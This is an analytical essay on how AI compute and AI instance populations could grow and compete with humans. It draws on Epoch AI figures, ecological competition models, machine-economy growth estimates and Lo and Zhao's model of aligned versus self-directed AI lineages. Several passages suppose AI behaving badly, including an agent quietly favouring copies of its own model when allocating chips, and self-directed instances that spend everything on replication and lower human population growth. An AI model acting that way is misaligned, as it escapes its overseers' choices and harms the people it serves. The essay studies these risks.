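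The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which means it doubled in less than eight months. The often-quoted doubling time of nine months refers to the new compute that manufacturers add each quarter rather than the total stock. These additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The two figures are compatible. Epoch AI also reports that companies installed 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If the stock tripled in 2025, it must have grown almost fourfold in 2024. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its annual growth will slowly approach 2.5-fold. Li's estimate that raw compute grew 2.6-fold in a year fits this pattern. On the same assumption, total sales would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

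Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and growth has slowed a good deal since then. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but that evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, and the table shows how long that takes at various growth rates. The human row is hypothetical because it assumes steady growth of about 0.85% a year, and the world's population will probably stop growing this century.

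| What grows | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Instances that copy themselves every hour, on idle chips | 1 hour | 3.3 hours |
| Capacity to run agents, 4.6-fold a year (Li) | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| Stock of AI compute, 3-fold in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| New compute per quarter, 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 30 months |
| Human population | 82 years | 270 years |

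While compute grew tenfold over 30 months, the human population would grow by about 2%, or 175 million people. At that pace, the hardware's growth rate would exceed the human population's by about 91% per year. The 10,000-fold change in the ratio would take about ten years, less than half a human generation, compared with 13 hours under hourly copying.

Ten more years of such growth would be hard to achieve, because compute would have to grow about 9,500-fold. The energy efficiency of leading chips doubles roughly every 2.7 years, so the chips would need about 700 times as much electricity as in late 2025, which is several times what the whole world generates today. The hardware doubling time will almost certainly lengthen before the ten years are up, unless chips improve much faster or electricity supply grows on an unprecedented scale.

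### Memory, power and construction

An AI chip needs advanced processor dies, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging step that joins the two, all of which are scarce. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced die production. AI companies can therefore get more dies by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but they have almost no one left to outbid for memory and packaging, so making more chips requires more factory capacity.

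A few firms control that capacity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the memory, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. Epoch AI considers memory perhaps the tightest limit as of late 2025. Output can grow only if all of these firms expand, so the slowest to expand limits the growth.

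Finished chips also need electricity. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. By late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to peak demand in New York State. A tenfold increase in compute over 30 months would require about five times as much power, because chips would become only about twice as efficient in that time.

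Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, faster than the stock of compute has grown. Money may run short sooner. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. But they can borrow the difference, and Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

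Unlike land, the chips that set this carrying capacity wear out. They last for several years, though the exact lifespan is disputed. Wear hardly matters while the stock is growing so fast, because by the growth figures above, about nine-tenths of the compute at the end of 2025 was less than two years old. If a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, the stock would stop growing and then, within several years, begin to shrink. Copying software would not reverse that decline, although more efficient models could offset it for a while.

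### More instances on the same chip

A more efficient model raises carrying capacity without new hardware, much as the newcomers in Reich's simulation could live twice as densely on the same land. The difference is much larger in Li and Bye's estimates, where the same chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents with the more efficient model as with the most capable ones.

Better hardware can also raise the number of instances by more than the growth in raw compute. Chips have to read a large part of the model from memory to produce a token, and a big model is spread over many chips that must exchange data, so capacity depends on memory speed and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that Li measured, according to an index that includes all three. Raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so better-balanced hardware accounts for the remaining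 gain of about 1.8-fold.

Some other gains are nearly exhausted. Developers have cut the precision of the numbers in AI calculations from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. As a rough rule, each halving doubles the number of operations a chip can do, so going from 32 bits to 4 increased it about eightfold. Epoch AI sees little or no room for further cuts.

The cost of using AI is falling much faster than any of these figures would suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI's David Roodman and Lynette Bye estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. It is tempting to multiply this by the 2.6-fold growth in compute and conclude that the number of instances could grow 34-fold a year. But the cost of a task is the product of three things:

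cost = tokens per task × compute per token × price of compute.

Of the three terms, only compute per token determines how many instances a chip can run at a given speed. Suppose a new model needs half as many tokens per task and a fifth as much compute per token, and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.3. The cost of the task falls 13-fold, but the chips can run only five times as many instances. Using half as many tokens lets each instance finish its tasks twice as fast, so the same population does more work. Cheaper compute lets one buyer rent more chips, but it does not by itself increase the number of chips in the world. A company can also lower its prices by accepting a smaller profit, which need not change the number of instances or their speed.

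The 13-fold figure is also an average of very different cases. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the annual fall ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

It also describes a fixed level of ability, but users tend to move to better models. *The Price of Progress* found that although the price of a given level of performance fell, the cost of running the benchmarks on current models stayed flat or rose, because newer models often use more compute per question. Someone satisfied with an old model's abilities could run many more copies of it each year. The number of copies of the best models grows more slowly, and it could even fall if the compute needed for each new model grew faster than the supply of chips.

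Demand could limit the number of AI agents more than hardware does. If a fifth of the compute in Li and Bye's main estimate served paying customers, that fifth would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for between a fifth and two-fifths of the agents that this part of the hardware could run. A reader replied that "at current API prices" is a big assumption because prices have been falling by half every quarter. If prices fell 13-fold, the same agents would bring in only $200 billion to $400 billion a year, which customers could easily afford, but the chips might no longer earn back their cost. Companies that foresaw this would order fewer chips, so the carrying capacity depends partly on what people are willing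 to pay for AI work.

### When one AI lineage replaces another

A small advantage in copying very quickly shifts the balance between two lineages that share full hardware. Suppose the chips have room for 100 million instances, and a new lineage starts with one instance for every ten of an old one. Each instance runs for an hour and then frees its place. For every 100 successors left by a group of old instances, an equally large group of new instances leaves 102. With this 2% advantage per hourly cycle, the ratio of new to old instances changes by the same factor of 10,000 as in the Neanderthal example after 460 cycles, or about 19 days.

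The new lineage overtakes the old one on the fifth day. Around that time it gains about half a million places an hour. After 19 days the old lineage still has about 100,000 instances, far more than most estimates of the Neanderthal population, and it would take 43 days in all to fall to one. Even then, someone could restart it from a stored file.

As with Zubrow's 2% higher mortality, the result depends on the time unit. If each instance ran for a day before freeing its place, the same 2% per cycle would take 460 days. Faster copying would help a lineage only if each free place went to whichever copy loaded first. If the software that assigns chips gives the place to the model a customer has ordered, a lineage that loads in half the time gains nothing.

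The human population does not change during those 19 days, because humans do not live on this hardware. The replacement could still matter to people if the new lineage were less safe than the old one.

Actual competition between AI developers is much slower than in the example. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This gives Anthropic an edge of the natural logarithm of 4 ÷ 3, or about 29% per year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold change in the ratio of their spending would take 32 years. Customers can switch models faster than companies can build computing capacity. If a model's share of usage fell from 50% to 45% in a month, its rivals would have an edge of about 20% per month. At that rate, a 10,000-fold change in the ratio of their usage would take just under four years.

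| Contest | Edge | Time for a 10,000-fold change |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI lineages, places free every hour | 2% per hour | 19 days |
| Two AI lineages, places free every day | 2% per day | 15 months |
| Rivals of a model whose share of usage falls from 50% to 45% in a month (hypothetical) | 20% per month | 3.8 years |
| Anthropic's compute spending against OpenAI's (Epoch AI) | 29% per year | 32 years |
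| Modern humans against Neanderthals, for comparison | 2% per generation | 11,500 years |

Anthropic's faster growth will probably not last for 32 years, because a developer losing market share would presumably cut its prices or release a better model. Neanderthals could not redesign themselves when their share of the population fell, but AI companies redesign their products several times a year.

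### Who sets the edge

The owners of the hardware ultimately decide what runs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had access to fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running. A developer can change a model's competitive edge in an afternoon by retiring a model or changing its price. Customers then decide how many instances of each model to pay for. They favour cheap, useful models, and how fast a model can copy itself hardly affects their choices.

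Governments influence this limit by deciding where chips may go. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. American export controls are one reason for the gap, but smugglers get around them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Control over who runs AI is therefore less complete than it appears from ownership figures, although the smuggled chips still went to people who wanted them.

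One use of AI within a company can grow much faster than the company's hardware as long as it takes compute from other uses. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's hardware has grown about fourfold a year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. If the coding agents used 1% of the company's compute today and both trends continued, they would need all of it in eight months. Well before then, OpenAI would have to choose between running the agents, serving paying customers and training new models.

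AI systems could come to make some of these choices themselves. An agent with a budget might decide which model to use for each part of a job, or a company might let software divide its chips among competing uses. An agent that even slightly preferred copies of its own model would give that lineage an advantage no customer had asked for. If the advantage were 2% per hourly cycle, people would have less than five days to notice the preference before the lineage overtook a rival that started with ten times as many instances.

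## A machine economy and the resources humans need

To displace people rather than other AI lineages, an AI population would have to take up land, energy or something else that keeps people alive. Flores's equations can't show how much overlap that requires, since both of his populations live on exactly the same resources. Ecologists drop this assumption in the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which date from around 1930. For H humans and M machines, they are

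dH/dt = r(H) × H × [1 − (H + a × M) ÷ K(H)]

dM/dt = r(M) × M × [1 − (M + b × H) ÷ K(M)].

As in the logistic equation, r(H) and r(M) are the growth rates with ample room, and K(H) and K(M) are the carrying capacities of each population without the other. The competition coefficients, a and b, measure resource overlap. The coefficient a is the number of people whose room one machine takes up, and b is the number of machines whose room one person takes up. In Flores's model, a and b both equal 1.

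Humans and machines can coexist stably only if a is less than K(H) ÷ K(M) and b is less than K(M) ÷ K(H). This means that adding one member to either population, human or machine, must slow that population's growth by a larger fraction than it slows the other's.

Suppose the resources could support 10 billion people on their own, and a and b are equal.

| Overlap (a and b) | Machines the resources could support alone | Humans in the end | Machines in the end |
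|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 billion | 0 | 20 billion |
| 0.2 | 20 billion | 6.25 billion | 18.75 billion |
| 0.2 | 40 billion | 2.1 billion | 39.6 billion |
| 0.2 | 50 billion | 0 | 50 billion |

With high overlap, the machines remove the humans. With low overlap, both survive, but only while something else keeps the number of machines down. Once the machines' capacity reaches 50 billion, their small demands on humans' resources add up to the whole supply. *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations* (Charret, Louzada and Costa, 2018) gives a shorter test for coexistence, that competition within the species must be stronger than competition between them, or a × b < 1 in this notation. In the last row, a × b is well below 1 and the humans still die out, so both of the longer conditions are needed.

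The growth rates r(H) and r(M) do not appear in the conditions, so faster copying brings the end state sooner without changing it. The exception is a contest in which each side harms the other more than it harms itself, as in a war. Charret and colleagues begin with such a case, setting competition at 0.5 within each species and 0.7 between them. In the standard equations, two otherwise identical species with these values cannot share the land, and whichever starts with more members wins. Faster reproduction can also decide which species survives in this case.

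Species' overlap in resource use can also change as they compete. When Charret and colleagues let their simulated species evolve, two populations that started with 500 members each came to use different resources and both survived, although one died out when they started with 800 each. The researchers wanted to explain two species of scarab beetle that seem to eat the same food, at the same times and in the same places, in equal numbers. Their model did not explain the beetles, which remain hard to reconcile with the exclusion principle.

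### What people and data centres both use

Data centres and people both use electricity, land, water and capital. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data centres' electricity consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the 2024 figure at 415 terawatt-hours, about 1.5% of world electricity consumption. If world consumption grew by 3% in 2025, the share rose to about 1.7%. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* reports an estimate of nearly 2% from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank. All these figures include data centres that do no AI work.

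Data centres' share of the world's electricity would have to double 5.9 times to go from 1.7% to 100%. The table assumes that the world's electricity supply stays fixed and that data centres can outbid every other user. The slower pace, a doubling about every five years, is based on the IEA's projection that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

| Doublings from 2025 | Data centres' share | Left for everything else | Years at the IEA's pace | Years at one doubling a year |
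|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7% | 93% | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 21 | 4 |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 26 | 5 |
| 5.9 | 100% | 0% | 30 | 5.9 |

Nearly three-quarters of the displacement happens in the last two doublings. But serious harm would begin well before the displacement was complete, because hospitals, water pumps and fertilizer plants need power too.

In practice, the world's electricity supply is growing, and globally data centres are not yet taking electricity from other users. The IEA expects data centres to use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, even after their consumption doubles. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, electricity use rose in every sector in 2025, and buildings, a category that includes data centres, accounted for nearly 45% of the increase.

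Local competition is sharper. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. New data centres can raise their neighbours' electricity bills where the grid has little spare capacity, but can lower them where it has plenty, because fixed costs are spread over more sales. Some American developers avoid the queue for grid connections by building their own gas plants, but they then compete with utilities for turbines. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025.

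Computers need little land. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines billions of machine workers packed into skyscrapers. Generating their power could take much more land. If a solar farm yields about 80 gigawatt-hours a year per square kilometre, 6,000 square kilometres of solar farms could power all of today's data centres. That is a little over twice the area of Luxembourg. The area would have to double another 13 times to equal the world's farmland, and builders could use deserts first. Water shortages are a more local problem, because data centres and many power plants use water for cooling and a dry region may have none to spare.

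The machine economy and humans already overlap heavily in their use of capital. The biggest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Savings that go into data centres can't also pay for houses or power lines, unless the data centres earn enough to increase total savings.

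### Machines that build machines

People currently decide how much of this capital to supply. A machine economy could supply its own if AI systems and robots could build chips, power plants and more robots without human labour. It would then grow by reproducing itself rather than through a steady inflow.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out how this would change economic growth. One kind of machine worker he had in mind was the "upload", a computer simulation of one particular person's brain, which could do that person's job and which anyone with the file could copy. His equation for total output is

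Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. While only people can supply labour, L grows as slowly as the human population. Once a machine can do any job, L includes machines too, and investors can add as many as they find profitable. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, technology improves by 1% a year and the human population grows by 1.5% a year. Output doubles every 16 years before machines can replace workers and every 18 months afterwards.

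The machine population grows faster than output, by about 80% a year, because computers keep getting cheaper. Its annual growth rate is about 78 percentage points higher than the human population's. Under the replacement law, the usual 10,000-fold change in the ratio of machines to humans would take just under 12 years.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought describe three stages of industrial growth. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots take over the physical work, and factories using today's technology could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, a guess based partly on how fast living things reproduce.

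Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tested the second stage against data on American industry. Government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds. Binder used them to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and all output went into expansion. If equipment worth $100, after replacing its own wear and supplying its own materials, produces new equipment at a rate of $59 a year, and all of it goes back into production, the stock doubles in 1.2 years.

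Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots remove that limit. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hanson, people do the work | 16 years |
| Hanson, machines can do any job | 18 months |
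| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories | About 1 year |
| Binder, everything reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| Binder, half of output consumed | 20 months |
| Binder, better production methods | 4 to 8 months |

The technical versions of Binder's estimates appear in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* and *The AI industrial explosion part 3*. They agree fairly well with Hanson's, but both sets of estimates assume full automation, so their agreement is little evidence about whether it will happen. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but finds high confidence unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how much physical bottlenecks and regulation would limit growth.

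Robot production is also starting from a very low level. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. The supply of one precision part limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years of the arrival of AI that can do all human cognitive work. Going from about 17,000 humanoids a year to 20 million takes ten doublings, or 30 years at today's average pace. Production would have to double every six months to get there in five years.

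A reader of Binder's analysis raised a similar worry about advanced chips, whose factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, but accepted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger sectors in the data. This is a weakness in the analysis because so few firms make the leading chips.

At first, most of the machine sector's growth would come from the existing economy. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, that economy diverts part of its output to the sector each year, much like the steady inflow of migrants in the Neanderthal models. Later, the sector grows mainly by reinvesting its own output, and the size of the inflow no longer affects its growth rate. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

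Such an economy would build power plants as it grew, so the count of 5.9 doublings from a fixed supply would no longer apply. Growth would be limited by things that factories can't make. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time towards two years. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth might raise world energy demand by only 1–4% by 2035, but its forecast covers ordinary productivity gains, not machines that replace the whole workforce.

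Another reader doubted that demand could keep up, and asked who would buy a car every other day. A third answered that people building automated factories on an alien planet would not need the local animals as customers. Owners who wanted military power, or a larger share than their rivals, could keep expanding without selling anything to the public. People's role as consumers therefore protects them less than it seems to.

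### How higher fertility wins when food is shared

Angus Chu, an economist at the University of Macau, has modelled human species competing for land in a way that connects these growth rates to living standards. Chu (2025), in *A Malthusian Model of Hybridization in Human Evolution*, mainly studies interbreeding, but without it the model reduces to a simple contest between two groups. Every adult gets an equal share of a fixed area of land, gathers food from it and spends part of the food on raising children. The number of children per adult is

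n = Ω × (Z ÷ N)^(1 − α), with Ω = γ × θ × l^α ÷ ρ.

Z is the land, N is the combined population and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly food production depends on labour rather than land. Ω, which Chu calls a group's Malthusian potential, rises with hunting skill (θ), hours of work (l) and the share of food given to children (γ), and falls with the amount of food needed to raise a child (ρ). As in Flores's model, crowding affects both groups equally, so the ratio of their populations is multiplied each generation by the ratio of their potentials.

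Suppose two groups hunt equally well, work equally long and need the same amount of food to raise each child, but residents use 30% of their food to raise children and newcomers use 30.6%. The newcomers' potential is then 2% higher, and the 10,000-fold change in the ratio of newcomers to residents takes about 465 generations.

The residents disappear because the newcomers can replace themselves on less food. If raising a child takes 30 units of food, a resident needs 100 units in total to raise one child, while a newcomer needs only 98. The newcomers keep multiplying until food per head falls to 98 units, at which point each resident raises 0.98 children. The newcomers end up slightly poorer than the residents were before the newcomers arrived.

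This result depends on the rule for dividing land. In Chu's basic model, a group that has more children automatically gets more territory. If each group instead owned half the land and could keep the other out, the newcomers would crowd only themselves and the residents would survive on 100 units each. AI systems today are closer to the second case. A company that starts a million more instances has to buy or rent what it uses, and doesn't automatically receive a million people's share of farmland.

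### Wages below the cost of living

The economic argument that AI could deprive people of income has the same structure. A machine worker also needs a certain income to replace itself, enough to cover its chips, power and repairs. If it earns more than that, investors profit by making another. Each extra copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers the wage, until a copy earns only its own cost. A person who does the same work can't charge more. If that cost is less than a person needs for food and shelter, human wages fall below subsistence while machines go on multiplying.

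In Hanson's model, once machines can do any job, wages fall with computer prices, halving every two years. At that rate, a $60,000 salary would in less than 12 years drop below $1,100, which is roughly the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

The equipment costs in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suggest how low wages could fall. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, and might replace 130 office workers if an AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. That is $3,300 of equipment per worker. Spreading this over five years and adding electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour gives around $730 a year, which is below the poverty line. For physical work, a share of a robot would add about $1,500.

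These figures are extremely uncertain. The brain estimate plausibly spans four orders of magnitude, and at the top of that range each worker would cost over $70,000 a year. Fast growth would also make capital more expensive. If investors could earn 59% a year by building factories, they would expect the same return from servers. The office worker's replacement would then cost about $2,700, which is still far less than office workers earn in rich countries.

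Wages can rise even when workers receive a smaller share of income. If output per person grows tenfold while labour's share falls by half, the average wage rises fivefold. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise growth and reduce labour's share dramatically, but that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the direction of technical change and the importance of natural resources. Hanson's model has no separate market for land, so it can't show what happens if machines make manufactured goods cheaper but raise the price of farmland.

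### Trade, ownership and law

Economists usually reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI with a robot can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI gives up 10 reports for each meal it cooks. If the number of AIs is fixed, the AI does better to write reports and trade some of them for meals, and the person could earn up to 10 reports an hour by cooking.

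Suppose instead that anyone can start another AI for 50 cents an hour. A meal then costs 5 cents, and nobody will pay the person more than 5 cents an hour for cooking. Trade still benefits both sides, but the person can't live on that wage. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee the price. It protects wages only while a shortage of chips keeps AI copies scarce and expensive.

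Wages also hold up better if some work needs people. Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and those workers would be valuable. Some work might need people simply because customers want to be served by a human. Hanson finds that if human-only jobs keep 5% of all income, down from the 25% that labour earned before, output doubles every 27 months and wages rise with it. Even if wages dropped overnight to a fifth of their previous level, they would recover in about five and a half years. This protection ends if machines learn the remaining tasks or customers stop caring who does them.

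Chu cites a 2005 model of Neanderthal extinction by Horan and colleagues in which the biologically less efficient of two human species dies out unless trade makes up for its disadvantage.

People who own machines don't need wages. In Hanson's model, income per person rises rapidly if humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, even as the income of each machine falls. But that fraction is hard to keep while living off it. Suppose capital can grow by 80% a year and people own half of it. If they consume half of their income while the owners of the other half reinvest everything, the other owners' capital grows 40 percentage points faster per year. After ten years, people's share has fallen from 50% to under 2%.

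Yet its capital has grown 55-fold in the same period. Those people would be outnumbered but much richer, at least in goods that machines can make. They would be worse off only in things whose supply can't grow, such as land, and only if prices rose as fast as total wealth. Ownership therefore protects people who have capital and can still afford land and food. It doesn't help the many who own little beyond their ability to work, unless someone redistributes the gains.

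Redistribution depends on law, as do the property rights that stop a larger population from taking the land. Governments could tax machine income, reserve farmland and water for people, or limit the number of robots. Binder thinks such limits would be hard to sustain because the industry could move to a state or country that allowed it. Binder also points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. This argument is weaker while the world depends on a few firms for advanced chips, because far fewer countries would need to agree on the limits.

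Binder also doubts that governments would go on protecting people they did not need. States have depended on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over their rulers. A government with automated industry and weapons could ignore the public, as the rulers of some oil-rich states already do. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, but it was already one before it found the oil. Laws that secure people's income and land would probably be easier to pass while governments still depend on human workers.

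## Lo and Zhao's model of human and AI populations growing together

AI systems depend on people too, because people build their hardware and restart them when they fail. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, published a model of when this dependence would protect humans from a faster-growing AI population. In the model, the behaviour of AI instances directly raises or lowers human population growth, and human help raises the number of instances. The model leaves out land, energy and food.

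### Two clocks

Lo and Zhao define an AI instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. This avoids the question of whether one loaded copy that holds many conversations is one individual or many. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so a human generation of 25 to 30 years spans M = 25 to 120 AI generations.

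Copying is thousands of times faster than the three-month AI generation Lo and Zhao use. A model that copied itself every hour would go through about 2,200 rounds of copying in that time. The longer interval makes sense here because Lo and Zhao want to know how AI behaviour changes over time. All the copies made in one generation share the same weights, and a lineage's behaviour mostly changes when someone trains a successor.

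In a normal AI generation, an instance earns enough to pay for m instances in the next one. Lo and Zhao call an instance *self-directed* if it spends everything on replication, and *aligned* if it spends a fraction c on a service to people, such as public health, leaving enough for only m × (1 − c) successors. With probability p, there is a shock instead, in which something the whole lineage shares fails, perhaps its weights, hardware or power supply. Instances then survive only if someone restores them. For each instance that goes down, the lineage restores h(A) by itself, and people restore another h(H) if they choose to help that instance.

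If people help only aligned instances, aligned behaviour works like insurance. The lineage pays a premium in normal times and loses fewer instances in a shock. A mixture usually grows fastest in the long run, and the best share of aligned behaviour is

f* = p/c − (1 − p) × h(A)/h(H),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The share rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of helping people. It also falls as the lineage becomes better at repairing itself, because human help is then worth less. None of this requires an AI system to plan ahead, since lineages with the best mixture simply leave more successors.

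### When faster growth removes humans

Human growth per generation in the model is

γ(H) + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d].

Here γ(H) is the growth rate without AI, f is the aligned share, b is the benefit of aligned behaviour and d is the harm from self-directed behaviour. E is people's exposure to AI, which starts at zero and rises with the number of instances per person, possibly towards a maximum.

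A self-directed lineage that gets no human help grows on average by

γ(A) = p × ln h(A) + (1 − p) × ln m

per AI generation. AI can therefore outgrow humans without their help if M × γ(A) is greater than γ(H). Lo and Zhao's Proposition 4 concerns this case. Humans survive if f* is above a required share,

f(req) = (d − γ(H)/E(max)) ÷ (b + d),

and shrink towards zero if it is below. Both populations keep growing if the share is high enough, although the number of instances per person may still rise without limit.

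Suppose an AI generation lasts six months, so M is 50. Numbers grow by half in a normal generation (m = 1.5), a shock comes once in 20 generations, and aligned behaviour uses 10% of an instance's resources. After a shock, the lineage restores one instance in five by itself, and people restore one for each aligned instance that failed. Then γ(A) is 0.305 per AI generation, or 15.2 per human generation. Without AI, the human population grows at a rate of 0.2 per generation, close to today's pace. The ratio of instances to people would rise 10,000-fold in about 15 years.

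Suppose also that at maximum exposure, set to 1, fully self-directed AI lowers human growth by 0.5 per generation and fully aligned AI raises it by 0.5. The required share is then (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 1, or 30%. The share that selection favours is 0.05/0.10 − 0.95 × 0.2, or 31%, so humans narrowly survive. Only the lineage's ability to repair itself varies in the table.

| Instances a lineage restores by itself | AI growth per year without human help | Aligned share that selection favours | Human growth per generation at maximum exposure |
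|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 72% | 40.5% | +11% |
| 1 in 5 | 84% | 31% | +1% |
| 2 in 5 | 97% | 12% | −16% |
| 3 in 5 | 105% | 0% | −26% |

AI far outgrows humans in every row, but humans die out only in the last two. M does not appear in the formula for the required share, so once AI can outgrow humans, shorter AI generations do not make human survival harder. If the greatest possible harm were smaller than humans' growth rate, say 0.15 per generation instead of 0.5, the human population would keep growing even if no AI instance were aligned.

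The decline is also slow. If the human population shrinks by 26% per generation, it takes almost 600 years to fall a thousandfold. But this depends on harm levelling off as AI becomes more numerous. If exposure had no maximum, the required share in the example would be 50%, and humans would die out in every row.

Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they assume the harm. They do not derive it from competition for land, energy or income, so the model cannot show whether a billion more instances would leave people with less food. Their definition of self-directed behaviour is also very broad. It includes an instance that writes software for a satisfied customer and spends all its earnings on more instances, and the model treats that instance as harmful. Population growth is also a poor measure of human welfare, since birth rates have fallen in most countries as they became richer.

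The model also assumes that without AI the human population would grow forever. If the population levels off this century, γ(H) will fall towards zero. In the example, that would raise the required share from 30% to almost 50%, and humans would eventually die out in every row of the table.

### More instances, less help for each

In the example, people can help every aligned instance equally well, however many there are. In Corollary 5, the total capacity for repairs is fixed, so each instance gets less help as AI numbers grow, and aligned behaviour becomes less advantageous.

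If the AI population in the example grew by just over 5%, the favoured share would drop below the required 30%. If it grew 2.6-fold, which would take three normal AI generations, or 18 months, the share would drop to zero. Since the lineage can keep growing without human help, the loss would eventually become permanent and humans would decline. In this version of the model, an increase in AI numbers is enough to remove humans, even if the technology stays the same.

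Growth has this effect only if AI can do without people. Lo and Zhao also simulated a lineage that could restore only three in every 10,000 instances by itself. It grew large enough during long runs of normal generations for alignment to disappear, but later shocks reduced its numbers and alignment returned.

Help becomes diluted when it depends on technicians or spare chips, which can serve only a limited number of instances. A software patch, however, can fix a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao assume repairs that work like patches elsewhere in the paper, so Corollary 5 applies to only some of the help AI systems need.

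People may also help the wrong AI instances. If they helped 90% of aligned instances and 10% of self-directed ones, the favoured share in the example would fall from 31% to 14%. Telling the two apart takes effort, but everyone benefits from aligned AI, whether or not they make that effort. Lo and Zhao show that if people inherit a tendency to make the effort and gain nothing extra from it, those who make it leave fewer descendants and gradually disappear. This threat seems weak in practice, because governments and companies can pay inspectors, and people also learn such habits from others besides their parents.

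### AI that cannot repair itself

Proposition 5 covers lineages that cannot restore any instances after a shock without people, so h(A) is zero. If human repair capacity also falls to zero as the human population shrinks, and exposure has a maximum, AI cannot drive the number of humans to zero. As humans become fewer, they restore fewer instances, and each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. That leaves fewer instances per person, so the harm lessens and humans recover.

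In one simulation of this case, the aligned share is 20%, well below the required 32%. The AI population grows while the human population declines. The AI population then collapses, humans recover, and AI starts to grow again. If human help stopped completely, the next shock would wipe out the AI population. With one shock per 20 AI generations, the chance of at least one shock in a human generation is 92%.

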